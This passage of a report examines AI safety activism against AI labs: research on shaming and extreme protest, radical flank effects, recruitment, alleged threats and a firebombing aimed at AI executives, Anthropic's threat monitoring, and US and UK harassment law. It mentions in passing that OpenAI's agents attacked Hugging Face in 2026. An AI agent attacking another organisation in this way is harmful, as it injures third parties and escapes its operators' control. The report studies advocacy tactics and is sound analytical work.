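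The closest evidence on how employees might react to moral reproach comes from experiments on meat-eaters. Minson and Monin (2011), in *Do-Gooder Derogation*, asked 47 meat-eating students for the first three words that came to mind about vegetarians. Nearly half gave at least one negative word, such as "preachy" or "self-righteous". The students thought vegetarians were slightly more moral than meat-eaters, but expected vegetarians to see a gap about nine times as large. The more superior they expected vegetarians to feel, the more negative their words were (correlation −0.52).

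In a second study, 255 students rated vegetarians on traits such as kindness and intelligence. Some first had to think about how vegetarians would judge them, while others gave their ratings before the subject came up. The first group rated vegetarians more harshly, by about a third of a standard deviation, even though no vegetarian had criticised them.

Lab employees may react in the same way to an advocate at the door, even a friendly one. A follow-up survey found that meat-eaters overestimated how harshly vegetarians judged them. On a scale from −3 (extremely immoral) to +3 (extremely moral), they expected a score of −1.14 but received −0.33. An advocate who doesn't think badly of employees may therefore need to tell them so, since shaming them would confirm their suspicion that advocates look down on them.

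In the second study, the students who had been harsher about vegetarians were afterwards slightly less keen to defend eating meat. Minson and Monin suggest that running down vegetarians made the students feel better about being judged, so they had less need to argue. If so, an engineer who complains about the protesters over lunch may still be taking in some of what they said. But the researchers had not predicted this result, it was only marginally significant before they adjusted for the students' opinions of vegetarians, and they wanted more research before anyone relied on it. The evidence is too weak for an advocate to take an employee's anger as a sign of progress.

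An earlier experiment that Minson and Monin describe suggests that employees and onlookers may react differently to someone who takes a stand. The task was to pick a burglar from a line-up in which the obvious culprit was the only African American. People who had not done the task preferred someone who refused it, calling it offensive, over someone who went along with it, but people who had already accused the Black suspect disliked the person who refused. They disliked that person less if they had first been able to affirm their own worth.

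A public resignation might similarly impress a student considering applying to a lab and annoy the colleagues who stay, but two senior colleagues publicly backed Jacob Coxon when he left Anthropic. Acknowledging what an employee has done well before objecting to the job may also help, although nobody seems to have tested this at a lab.

These experiments measured students' opinions of other people, and eating meat is a much smaller part of someone's life than a career. But their results are consistent with Boaz Barak's angry reply when commenters hinted at a comparison between lab staff and Nazis, and with the canvassing experiments described earlier, in which non-judgemental conversations changed attitudes slightly. Together, this evidence suggests that shaming people is a poor way to persuade them.

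### Does extreme protest lose public support?

Most experiments suggest that shaming and blockades don't win over the public, which might otherwise have made them worthwhile. In *The activist's dilemma* (2020), Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff reported six experiments, with 3,399 participants in total according to Psyciencia. The causes included animal rights, opposition to Donald Trump and opposition to abortion. Participants supported a movement less when its activists blocked highways or vandalised property than when they protested moderately. In five of the six experiments, participants' dislike of the protest also reduced their support for the cause itself.

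*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements*, an earlier version of the research, found that self-described activists were nonetheless willing to use extreme tactics because they thought these would win people over. It also counted inflammatory rhetoric as extreme, so the finding may apply to a protester who calls employees murderers as well as one who chains their doors.

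The largest test, described in *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, was an experiment in France with a representative sample of 8,001 people. Participants learned about a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure. Compared with a control group, people who learned about the extreme actions were less willing to join the climate movement and less supportive of both the activists and policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, with larger drops for more extreme actions.

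Two smaller studies had results more favourable to the cause. According to Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025), Nylund and colleagues asked 178 Australian psychology students and 511 people in the UK to read about climate protests. Some protesters held placards at a peaceful rally, while others blockaded property and sprayed it with paint. Extreme tactics made people think worse of the activists, but the researchers found no evidence that these tactics reduced support for the wider movement or for action on climate change.

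The French study is much larger than the other two, so it could detect a small loss of support that they would miss. Advocates planning a blockade should assume that it will make their group less popular and might also reduce support for regulation.

Ozden, in *Feinberg et al., 2020*, objects that these experiments leave out the main advantage of radical protest, which is that far more people hear about it. Everyone in an experiment reads about the protest, whether it is a quiet march or an attack on a painting. Suppose 10,000 people hear about a march and it wins over 2% of them, while a million people hear about a blockade and it wins over only 0.1%. The march gains 200 supporters and the blockade gains 1,000.

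The objection holds only if the blockade wins over more people than it puts off. If it instead loses 0.1% of those who hear about it, the extra attention loses the movement 1,000 supporters. The French results suggest this is more realistic, because people who read about extreme protests ended up less supportive than people who read about no protest. Publicity could still help by getting people to think about a subject they had ignored, which a short experiment can't measure. But AI protests haven't reliably attracted that publicity, as Stop AI found when its first San Francisco trial began.

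None of these experiments tested a hunger strike or the shaming of a named engineer. Someone fasting on a pavement doesn't obstruct anybody, so the public may dislike the striker less than it dislikes people who block a road.

### Do radicals help moderates?

Radicals can harm their own reputation while improving that of a more moderate group. The sociologist Herbert Haines called this the radical flank effect. He studied donations to seven major civil rights organisations in the United States between 1952 and 1970, and found that moderate organisations received more money from white donors when radical action was at its height (Waging Nonviolence, 2022). The effect can also be negative, if radicals make the whole movement look unreasonable.

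Donation records can't separate cause from effect, since radicals may turn to harsher tactics because moderates are already getting most of the attention. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) addressed this problem with two online experiments involving 2,772 people in all. Participants read about one activist group and then about a second, moderate group. The description of the second group was always the same, but the description of the first varied in how radical its aims and its tactics were.

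In the animal rights experiment, the radical version of the first group blocked traffic and threw blood and entrails over meat trucks. In the climate experiment, it damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at their employees' cars. People who read about these tactics liked the radical group much less but liked the moderate group slightly more. The moderates' gain was about 0.14 standard deviations in both experiments. In the climate experiment, average support for them was 73 instead of 69. The researchers found no loss of support for the movements' broader goals.

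Radical aims made almost no difference, and people seemed to judge the groups by what they did. This counts against the idea, held by some PauseAI volunteers, that their blunt demands will make listeners more willing to accept a milder proposal. It also suggests that Stop AI's call for a permanent ban would not, on its own, make a temporary pause sound moderate.

Simpson and colleagues warn that their design may have favoured a positive result, because participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other. The contrast might be weaker if people heard about the groups weeks apart.

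A real campaign provided a tougher test in November 2022, when the British group Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London. *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) reports surveys of the same 1,415 people before and after the protests. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. The UN climate conference, held at the same time, could have caused the rise. But people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, which is harder to attribute to the conference.

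The effect was small. Each extra point of awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with 0.09 points more support for Friends of the Earth, and average awareness rose by only 0.21 points. On those figures, Just Stop Oil accounts for about a third of an already slight increase in that support. Greater awareness of the group was not associated with more support for climate policies. It was weakly associated with less support, mainly among people who were already sceptical, but this could easily have been chance.

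Other researchers have not consistently found the effect. The French experiment found no gain for a moderate climate group. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports mixed results from two experiments, one with 485 people about a dispute over university catering in the UK and another with 455 about fracking in the United States. The evidence for a small benefit to moderates is reasonable, but not strong enough to justify a tactic that does harm in other ways.

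*They're going too far* reports an experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults, in which moderate climate activists gained public support when they actively distanced themselves from radical ones. PauseAI already does this. Its chief executive, Maxime Fournes, called direct action "extremely counterproductive" in a Guardian report republished by Formosa Deportiva, and predicted that it would give labs "a golden opportunity" to portray the whole movement as criminal.

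That is a risk if the public can't tell the groups apart. By the end of the M25 campaign, 92% of people surveyed said they had heard of Just Stop Oil, and Friends of the Earth was already well known. Stop AI and PauseAI are much younger and smaller. Someone who hears that "AI protesters" chained a company's doors may not know that PauseAI expelled the people who wanted to do it, so the contrast between the groups may not help PauseAI.

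### Have protests changed what labs do?

An unpopular protest can still change a company's conduct. Michaël Trazzi, who fasted outside Google DeepMind, told Transformer that a one-day protest isn't an effective way to pressure a company, and that protesters have to come every day and keep "actually being annoying". That may get protesters noticed, but neither Anthropic nor DeepMind responded to the fasts.

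None of the larger protests that followed is known to have won its demand either. The nearest thing to a success came when Dario Amodei signed the July 2026 letter, four months after marchers outside Anthropic had demanded that he commit to a pause. But the letter asked for much less than that, and its signatories had other reasons for signing. A protest could also influence a lab without the lab admitting it. Managers who expect a crowd outside might delay a launch or word a safety policy more carefully, but outsiders wouldn't know, so advocates can't yet count such effects as results.

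Protesters have a better record with governments, even when the public dislikes them. The British group Insulate Britain blocked major roads in 2021 to demand better home insulation. Drivers hated it, and the group itself said it had failed. But Social Change Lab, which studies protest, credits it with making insulation a much more prominent issue. Transformer reports that more moderate groups then won real changes in policy.

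In *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*, Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026) analysed news coverage and opinion surveys. They found that Just Stop Oil did little to raise awareness of climate change in general, but drew attention to new oil and gas licences and forced politicians to take a position on them. It did not turn the public or policymakers against Britain's net zero policies. Its effect on support for the climate movement and its role in provoking harsher treatment of protesters were less clear.

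New licences were a good target because the government could refuse to grant them. Campaigners against facial recognition had a similar advantage, and Waging Nonviolence (2025) credits activists with bans in cities such as San Francisco. It also notes that these victories have addressed specific local harms rather than the larger risks of AI. An AI safety group could campaign for an equally specific law, such as one requiring labs to test models before release. Stop AI's shift from targeting OpenAI to targeting San Francisco's legislators makes sense for this reason, though a city can't do much to stop a worldwide AI race.

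### Are labs like egg buyers?

Some AI campaigners look to animal charities for evidence that companies will give in to pressure. Tyler Johnston modelled his watchdog, the Midas Project, partly on the charities' campaigns. Since about 2015, these charities have persuaded hundreds of food companies to promise to stop buying eggs from caged hens. They usually begin with a private request. If the company refuses, they attack its brand with protests, advertisements and complaints on social media, and stop as soon as it agrees.

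McDonald's promised in 2015 to switch to cage-free eggs in its American restaurants within ten years, and announced in early 2024 that it had done so. The share of American hens kept outside cages rose from about 6% to about 40% over roughly the same period. Pressure from the charities was not the only cause, because California and several other states also banned the sale of eggs from caged hens. Some companies have also missed their deadlines. Still, this is an impressive record for fairly small organisations, and it shows that pressure can work on firms with no particular sympathy for the cause.

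A lab has much more to lose than a restaurant chain.

| | Campaign against caged eggs | Campaign for a lab to pause |
|---|---|---|
| What the company gives up | One way of producing an ingredient | More powerful models, its central product |
| Cost of agreeing alone | Slightly dearer eggs | Perhaps its place in the race |
| What rivals can do | Keep using cheaper eggs | Take its customers, investors and researchers |
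| How outsiders check the promise | Inspect farms and purchase records | Find out what the lab is secretly training |

McDonald's could agree to campaigners' demands and keep selling breakfast, but a lab that stopped training more powerful models would give up the reason investors backed it. Most companies will put up with a lot of bad publicity before doing that.

Staff also play a different role in campaigns against AI labs. A restaurant chain's employees have little to do with where it buys eggs, but a lab depends on its researchers, so a campaign that makes them ashamed to work there could seriously harm the lab. Yet a researcher who leaves Anthropic in disgust can be doing the same work at a rival within weeks, and the campaign would then have hurt one company without slowing AI development. It would have more effect on development if researchers left the industry, or if it targeted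 several labs at once.

The comparison is closer when campaigners ask for something small. PauseAI, for example, has campaigned over DeepMind's failure to keep specific voluntary promises about testing. Keeping such a promise requires little of a lab, and the public can see whether it has published the results. Elliot Callender's demand for a warning label on Anthropic's products is similar. A series of small victories wouldn't amount to a pause, but the animal charities' demands were also limited, and didn't include asking McDonald's to stop selling meat.

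The European protests against genetically modified (GM) crops in the late 1990s are a better comparison for the larger demand. *Go Mobilize* looks at them for lessons on pausing AI. The companies that made GM seeds profited enormously from them, so they had strong reason to resist. The protesters still won in Europe, without needing the companies to agree. Supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their own products, and the European Union approved no new GM crops for cultivation from the late 1990s until 2004.

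American farmers kept planting GM crops throughout. That hardly mattered to European shoppers who didn't want to eat them. But a European ban on training powerful models would not protect Europeans from a model built by an American or Chinese lab, so AI campaigners need to win internationally.

### Does shame hurt the wrong labs?

In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander concluded that a campaign to shame AI companies would probably backfire, because it would do most harm to the companies most responsive to shaming. He still thought it strange that people who feared AI got on so well with the companies building it, as if Greenpeace and Exxon belonged to the same "fossil fuel community" and went to the same parties.

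At the time he thought these were DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which employed people who worried about safety and took advocates' arguments seriously. He argued that if their leaders changed their minds, or their staff complained and quit, companies that cared less about safety would catch up. Using invented dates, he asked whether readers would prefer OpenAI to build superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048.

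He also feared losing the benefits of friendly relations with the labs. The labs paid for safety teams, gave them access to the latest models and were willing to discuss common rules on publishing dangerous research. Many AI researchers were neutral or mildly positive about safety. A hostile campaign might lead them to see safety advocates the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists, as people out to destroy their way of life.

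Alexander acknowledged that a long enough delay could change the answer. Suppose a careful lab would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if it built superintelligence in 2040, and a careless one would have a 30% chance that year. Shaming the careful lab out of the race helps if the careless lab takes until 2044 and safety research in the meantime brings its risk below 20%. If the risk only falls to 25%, the campaign has made things worse. Nobody knows the real numbers, so an advocate who shames a single lab can't know whether doing so will help.

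A much larger share of Anthropic's staff than of Google DeepMind's signed the July 2026 letter, which is some evidence that pressure would affect the labs unevenly. If worried employees are the most likely to resign when advocates shame them, Anthropic would lose the most people.

One reply to Alexander is that the labs differ less than he thought. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US sees them all as part of the same race, and told Transformer that campaigners "shouldn't trust industry" or let it set the narrative. If he is right, shaming Anthropic wouldn't put anyone much worse in control of the future. Alexander himself thought Anthropic would probably end up racing like the others.

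Labs can also use this argument to excuse almost anything. Every lab can say that a rival is less careful, and Coxon said this belief kept Anthropic's staff in the race. If advocates must never embarrass the most responsible lab, that lab can avoid all criticism just by staying slightly better than the next one.

Alexander's argument is strongest against shaming one lab's staff until they leave, and much weaker against a demand that applies to every lab. Alexander himself discussed asking governments for rules that would slow the whole industry. Trazzi's conditional pause also avoids the problem, because no lab has to stop until its main rivals do. Advocates can press Anthropic hard to promise such a pause without giving Meta or a Chinese lab an advantage.

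### What brings people into the movement?

The clearest numbers on recruitment come from PauseAI. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, the group's volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week. They reached 681 in the week Coxon resigned in September. The Guardian got these figures from PauseAI, and they don't show how many of the people who signed up went on to do anything. But Fournes said that many existing volunteers had suddenly decided to give the cause much more of their time.

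PauseAI also held protests that week, so some of the 681 may have joined because of them. The timing still suggests that most joined because of alarming news. Sign-ups had already doubled after the Hugging Face attack, and none of PauseAI's earlier protests is known to have produced nearly as many in a week.

Confrontation attracts an audience, but few of those people join. Pull the Plug's conference speech was popular on Instagram, but the group had only about 300 members. One member, Emma, who had never taken direct action before, told the Guardian that she joined after a summer of growing alarm about the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's warning. The group gave her a way to act on that alarm. People like her may prefer a bold group to one that only hands out leaflets, even if its boldness puts off many others.

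Marches have grown from a very low base. The first large one in London, in early 2026, was several times the size of PauseAI's protest there the previous summer. Hundreds of people came to another after the Hugging Face attack, according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US once explained the small turnouts by saying that people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting".

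Warning about extinction may also limit recruitment. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports a trial that Social Change Lab ran in March 2026 with 3,467 British adults. Participants read about different harms from AI, and the researchers then measured how willing they were to act. Human extinction came last, with a score of 14 out of 100. Other research by the same organisation found that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat.

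Yet the biggest rush of volunteers came in the week when Coxon warned that AI could kill everyone. The trial studied the general public, whereas PauseAI needed only a few hundred people out of the millions who may have seen the news. Coxon had also helped build the technology and had just given up his job, which gave him an authority that a written description of extinction lacks. The trial also took place months before the Hugging Face attack, and the same words may have sounded more plausible in September.

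Volunteers in the street have heard the same mix of worries. Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI's British branch, said that leafleting outside Brixton tube station in London that autumn was "the easiest flyering we've ever done", with someone stopping to talk every few minutes. Most of the concerns he heard were about children's thinking skills at school and sloppy work in offices. He heard more about AI killing everyone from younger people than from older ones.

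Companies plan at least 21 data centres in Scotland, and a 100-year-old countryside charity that campaigned on the issue grew its supporter list from 400 to 4,000. Its supporters study cooling systems and file freedom of information requests. The charity's growth suggests that a movement can recruit quickly without confronting anyone who works at a lab, if what it opposes is visible from people's homes. But many of those supporters may care more about the countryside than about superintelligence, and they might lose interest if the data centres went somewhere else.

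## When does pressure become harassment or a threat?

Pressure becomes harassment when someone repeatedly targets a particular person in a way that would seriously distress most people. It becomes a threat when someone conveys that they mean to hurt somebody. Marches, leaflets and most chants outside a lab are neither. But between November 2025 and August 2026, several people allegedly threatened or attacked AI companies' executives and staff. One had co-founded Stop AI and another had posted in PauseAI's online forum. The others have no known connection to AI safety groups.

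### The OpenAI lockdown

On Friday 21 November 2025, OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay inside. WIRED reported that the company's communications team had warned on Slack that a man from Stop AI had "expressed interest in causing physical harm to OpenAI employees" and had visited the company's sites before. Shortly before 11 am, someone had called 911 about a man allegedly making threats near the offices, and a police radio recording included an allegation that he might have bought weapons. A senior security team member later wrote that there was no sign of an active threat, but OpenAI still told employees to take off their badges when they left and to avoid wearing its logo.

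Stop AI's public statement identified the man as Sam Kirchner. He had broken with the group that month, apparently because he thought it was retreating from its more radical message, according to Morgan. Stop AI said he assaulted a member who refused to give him access to the group's money. He also renounced non-violence, and the member feared he might get a weapon and use it against people building superintelligence.

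Stop AI kept him away from the money, told the police about its fears and expelled him. Members met him later on the day of the assault, when he accepted responsibility and agreed to admit publicly what he had done. They were in touch with him until Thursday evening and didn't think he was an immediate danger. On Friday morning they found his home unlocked and empty. The group then contacted security staff at the major American AI companies and published its statement to warn anyone else who might be at risk.

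Stop AI said it knew of no specific threat, so the public case against Kirchner consists of allegations by OpenAI, a 911 caller and his former colleagues. The group was responsible to report one of its own founders, although it seems to have warned the companies only after he disappeared. An earlier warning would have given staff more time to protect themselves, but it might also have labelled an angry man a potential killer because of one fight.

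PauseAI US condemned violence and threats of violence "categorically" and said it had never worked with Stop AI. It also disclosed that it had organised a protest outside OpenAI with Kirchner in February 2024, before he helped found Stop AI.

Some readers objected to the end of Stop AI's statement, which told Kirchner that he hadn't yet crossed a line he couldn't come back from, and finished with "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win." One thought the slogan was inappropriate on a day when hundreds of people feared he might attack them, and said Kirchner should never work on AI issues again. Another assumed the group only meant that he hadn't seriously hurt anyone. Stop AI may have wanted to keep a distressed man from feeling he had nothing left to lose, but OpenAI's employees were also reading the statement.

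### The attack on Sam Altman's house

Prosecutors say that on 10 April 2026 Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old Texan, threw a petrol bomb at Altman's San Francisco home. It set fire to an outside gate, and security staff put the fire out. Less than an hour later he went to OpenAI's headquarters, where he allegedly told guards he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside (OPB, *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home*, 2026). Police arrested him there, and nobody was hurt.

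Prosecutors say he was carrying a document that warned of humanity's "impending extinction", threatened Altman and listed the names and addresses of other AI executives. SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House* (2026) adds that the document allegedly urged others to continue his work.

The state charged Moreno-Gama with the attempted murder of Altman and a security guard, attempted arson and attempted criminal threats. These charges carry between 19 years and life in prison. The two federal charges carry maximum sentences of 10 and 20 years, according to AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026). He pleaded not guilty to the state charges in May. His public defender, Diamond Ward, blamed a mental health crisis and accused prosecutors of overcharging him to win favour with Altman.

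On 8 July, the court heard that his diagnosis could qualify him for diversion, which replaces prosecution with treatment. Ward said the defence wasn't seeking diversion for now. She said he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time and was receiving treatment, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, when prosecutors must show they have enough evidence for a trial.

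Police have also considered whether he had help. In June they were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout (Maxwell 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*). The call alone is weak evidence that she knew what he was planning.

Moreno-Gama had some contact with organised advocacy. PauseAI said he had no role in the group but had joined its Discord forum about two years earlier and posted about 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, though one had been flagged as "ambiguous", according to an AP report carried in Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026). That is fewer than two messages a month and a much weaker tie than Kirchner's, but a man now accused of attempted murder had still spent time among people who wanted a pause, without adopting their commitment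 to peaceful means.

### Who else has made threats?

*The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026), a Wall Street Journal article, reported that San Francisco police had responded to several threats against employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. Five days after the attack on Altman's house, a man followed an employee into Anthropic's lobby and showed a guard an envelope with a top executive's name on it. He said the executive was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone. The encounter ended without violence or an arrest. In the same month, a man who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a false name allegedly threatened employees' children online, as punishment for what he claimed was a theft.

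| When | Alleged incident | Known tie to an AI safety group |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Threat to OpenAI staff, linked to Kirchner | Co-founder of Stop AI, which had just expelled him |
| 10 April 2026 | Firebombing of Altman's house and threats at OpenAI | About 34 messages in PauseAI's forum, but no role in the group |
| Days later | Possible shots near Altman's home | None |
| 15 April 2026 | Warning in Anthropic's lobby that an executive would be killed | None |
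| April 2026 | Online threat to the children of Anthropic staff | None |
| August 2026 | Remark to Claude about having Dario Amodei "in his sights" | None |

Some of these incidents may have little to do with AI safety. The job applicant complained about a supposed theft. Police arrested a man and a woman after the possible shooting, but The Daily Wire's *AI-Related Violence Spikes, CEO Targeted* acknowledged that nobody had confirmed a connection to Altman. Counting every such case as "anti-AI violence" makes the movement look more dangerous than the evidence justifies.

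An employee who receives a threat can't easily make these distinctions, though. Someone who has just hidden a company badge on the way home can't tell whether the stranger approaching with a leaflet is from PauseAI or someone like the man in the lobby. Advocates who have never threatened anyone therefore have to work harder to seem safe.

### Does calling people evil make violence likelier?

After the attack on Altman's house, District Attorney Brooke Jenkins asked the country to reflect on the "often incendiary rhetoric" about AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Altman published a photograph of his husband and young son, hoping to evoke empathy. He also suggested that a critical profile in The New Yorker that week might have contributed to the attack.

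One argument for toning down advocates' language is that calling an engineer a murderer who is about to kill everyone makes stopping that engineer by force look like self-defence. Nearly everyone who hears the accusation will reject that conclusion, but if a post reaches a million readers, a single reader who accepts it could be enough to lead to violence. Geoffrey Miller's campaign to stigmatise lab staff as evil was explicitly non-violent, but he couldn't control how a disturbed reader would act on the word. To reduce this risk, PauseAI US bans figurative language from its protests if someone could mistake it for a threat. It describes its task as delivering "a moral message, never a threat".

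The opposing argument is that this lets violent people decide what everyone else may say. If AI could kill everyone, people need to hear it, and some lab leaders have themselves said that it could. Altman wrote after the attack that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified". Blaming a magazine profile is especially hard to defend, because by that standard no one could write critically about a powerful person if an unstable stranger might read it. Moreno-Gama's lawyer says he was psychotic. If so, the wording of an article or a placard may have made little difference.

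The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of speech. The phrase "impending extinction", which prosecutors quote from Moreno-Gama's document, is a prediction about AI, not an insult to the people who build it. Advocates can stop using the word "murderer" and still say everything they believe about the danger, but they can't drop that prediction without abandoning their cause.

Some research has examined whether moral and violent language encourages violence. Marlon Mooijman and colleagues studied the 2015 protests in Baltimore over Freddie Gray, who died after an injury in police custody. They found that moral language on Twitter rose on days when protests turned violent, and that its hourly frequency helped predict later arrests. In their experiments, people accepted violence at a protest more readily when they saw the issue as a moral one and believed that others agreed with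 them. This result fits the worry about a forum in which everyone agrees that lab employees are evil. But people also post angrily because of events on the street, so the Twitter data can't show that the posts caused any violence.

The political scientist Nathan Kalmoe tested milder language, such as a politician's promise to "fight" for something. These metaphors made people with aggressive personalities more supportive of political violence, but had no such effect on people in general. This supports the idea that a few listeners react very differently from the rest. But Kalmoe measured opinions, and very few people who say in a survey that violence is acceptable ever attack anyone.

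None of this research involved AI, and no public evidence connects the word "evil" to Kirchner or Moreno-Gama. Still, the label rarely persuades employees, so advocates would lose very little by dropping it. Being careful is also in their own interest. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that violence can "bring the whole movement down" by tarnishing everyone in it.

Protest groups might also prevent violence by giving frightened people something peaceful to do. Ward said her client had been "publicly advocating for peaceful measures", so this evidently didn't work for him, but nobody can count the people it did work for.

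### How the companies watch for threats

Anthropic's response has itself become controversial. In a September 2026 investigation for The American Prospect, Boguslaw reported that Anthropic was building an extensive system to monitor activists who oppose rapid AI development, and called its approach "pre-crime". Other outlets soon repeated the claim.

In a job advertisement titled *Enterprise Threat Intelligence Lead, Global Safety, Intelligence & Security*, Anthropic seeks someone to "identify, assess, and track global threats", and lists activism among them, along with terrorism, crime and hostile states. According to the advertisement, a separate team assesses individuals and groups who may endanger staff. Boguslaw quotes a similar advertisement for a more junior specialist, whose duties also include investigating threats and collecting information from public sources.

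The other main source is a podcast in which Anthropic's security managers talked to the head of Samdesk, which sells alerts about breaking events. One manager described an executive's trip to a city where activists had planned a protest. The organisers moved it earlier, Samdesk gave Anthropic about an hour's notice, and the security team took the executive into the hotel through a service entrance. Another manager said he wanted to move from reacting to incidents towards "proactive and predictive" work.

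Anthropic didn't respond to Boguslaw, but it had told the Wall Street Journal in July that it tracks "concerning behavior over time through a person-of-interest process" so that it can catch escalation early. According to the Journal, Anthropic's security staff were already tracking several of the people involved in incidents that the company reported to police.

The phrase "pre-crime" suggests more than this evidence supports. Taking an executive through another door doesn't punish or even identify any protester, and a company whose staff receive death threats should try to spot people who are becoming dangerous. The advertisements and the podcast don't establish whether Anthropic keeps files on peaceful protesters, but Anthropic listed activism as a threat without saying that it meant only violent or unlawful activism. In another advertisement, for a *Protective Intelligence Specialist*,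 the company says its security team protects its "people, assets, operations, and reputation". A peaceful hunger strike endangers only the company's reputation. Anthropic could answer much of the criticism by saying publicly what puts someone on its list, how long they stay there and whether attending a lawful protest is ever enough.

Reporting people to the police raises a similar problem. Anthropic told San Francisco police about a man who had told Claude that he had bought a rifle and had Amodei "in his sights". Clubic's *Anthropic surveille-t-elle les militants anti-IA avec un système de « précrime » ?* says he sent the message on 14 August and Anthropic reported it five days later, but Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* says the company called the police the year before. Anthropic refused to show officers the messages,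 citing internal policy. The man later said he had been joking, and police didn't arrest him.

Anthropic had good reason to report a message like that. Withholding the message itself from the police is harder to defend, since they couldn't judge for themselves whether he was serious. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, had some sympathy for the company because it could face serious liability if it stayed silent and someone was attacked. He also warned that as AI companies become more hated, they will feel more pressure to report people, including people whom the police should leave alone.

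Police have begun watching for trouble. An intelligence centre serving the Philadelphia area circulated a bulletin about growing hostility to AI on social media and warned that destructive acts offline might follow, according to Gizmodo's *Philly Cops Are Reportedly Monitoring Anti-AI Memes, According to Internal Alert*. Jokes about data centres don't reliably show who will attack one, and people who think the police are reading their posts may be less willing to join even a lawful march.

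### What American law allows

An advocate can lawfully offer an engineer a leaflet on the pavement outside a San Francisco lab, or hold a sign there that calls the company's work evil. American courts protect speech on public pavements especially strongly. A city can limit noise or keep a doorway clear if its rules don't depend on the message, but it can't ban a protest because the staff find it upsetting. The lobby is private property, and the forecourt may be too, as police reminded Stop AI's blockaders.

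Naming people to embarrass them is usually lawful too. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), the Supreme Court considered a boycott of white-owned shops in Mississippi. At meetings, organisers had read out the names of Black customers who broke the boycott. The court held that speech doesn't lose its protection just because it embarrasses people or pressures them to act. Advocates who publicly criticise lab employees by name can rely on the same principle.

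Now suppose the advocate follows the engineer to the train every evening, keeps sending messages after being asked to stop, and waits outside the engineer's gym. In California the engineer can ask a judge for a civil harassment order. The engineer has to show violence, a credible threat of violence, or a series of acts that seriously alarms, annoys or harasses the engineer and has no legitimate purpose. A series of acts must also cause the engineer substantial emotional distress that a reasonable person would feel too. Constitutionally protected speech doesn't count. The order can last up to five years, and breaking it is a crime. Since 2025 employers have also been able to seek orders for harassed employees, so a lab could go to court on the engineer's behalf.

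Protesting outside the engineer's home may also break local law. Opponents of abortion repeatedly picketed a doctor's house in Brookfield, Wisconsin, in groups of 11 to more than 40. The town then banned picketing at people's homes, and the Supreme Court upheld the ban in *Frisby v. Schultz* (1988). The court reasoned that people can avoid unwelcome speech in most places but are trapped when it surrounds their house. It read the ban as covering only pickets aimed at a single home, so protesters could still march through the neighbourhood. The ruling lets towns pass such bans but doesn't impose one, so whether an advocate may protest outside an engineer's house depends partly on local rules.

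A threat can be a crime even if the speaker never intends to carry it out. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must show at least that the speaker consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take the words as a threat of violence. Context can turn words that look harmless into a threat. In 2002, a federal appeals court whose rulings cover California decided that posters naming abortion doctors and calling them guilty were threats. The posters contained no explicit threat, but other doctors had been murdered after similar posters appeared. After the attack on Altman's house, an advocate who published a list of AI executives' home addresses under the word "murderers" would be taking a serious legal risk and might terrify the people listed.

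### What British law allows

British law also protects peaceful protest, but police can impose conditions on marches and assemblies, and prosecutors can charge people who obstruct a road or pavement. The Protection from Harassment Act 1997 makes it a crime in England and Wales to harass someone through a course of conduct, which normally means at least two incidents. Causing alarm or distress can count as harassment. The court asks whether a reasonable person with the same information would have realised that the conduct was harassment, so an advocate's sincere belief in the cause is not enough to avoid conviction. An advocate does have a defence if the conduct was reasonable in the circumstances.

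Since Parliament widened the Act in 2005, protesters who harass two or more people to make somebody stop a lawful activity can break the law with a single incident against each person. A group that harassed ten DeepMind engineers once each, to make them or their employer stop training models, could therefore commit an offence. Politely handing each engineer a leaflet would not be harassment. Police can also order people to leave the area around a home if they are there to persuade someone to give up a lawful activity and are likely to cause harassment, alarm or distress. Since 2005, protesting outside a home in that way has itself been an offence.

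### The campaign against Huntingdon Life Sciences

Those British restrictions on protesting at homes were in large part a response to a campaign against Huntingdon Life Sciences, a company in Cambridgeshire that tested drugs and chemicals on animals. In 1997 a television documentary showed its staff mistreating dogs. Two years later, activists founded Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty (SHAC) to close the company.

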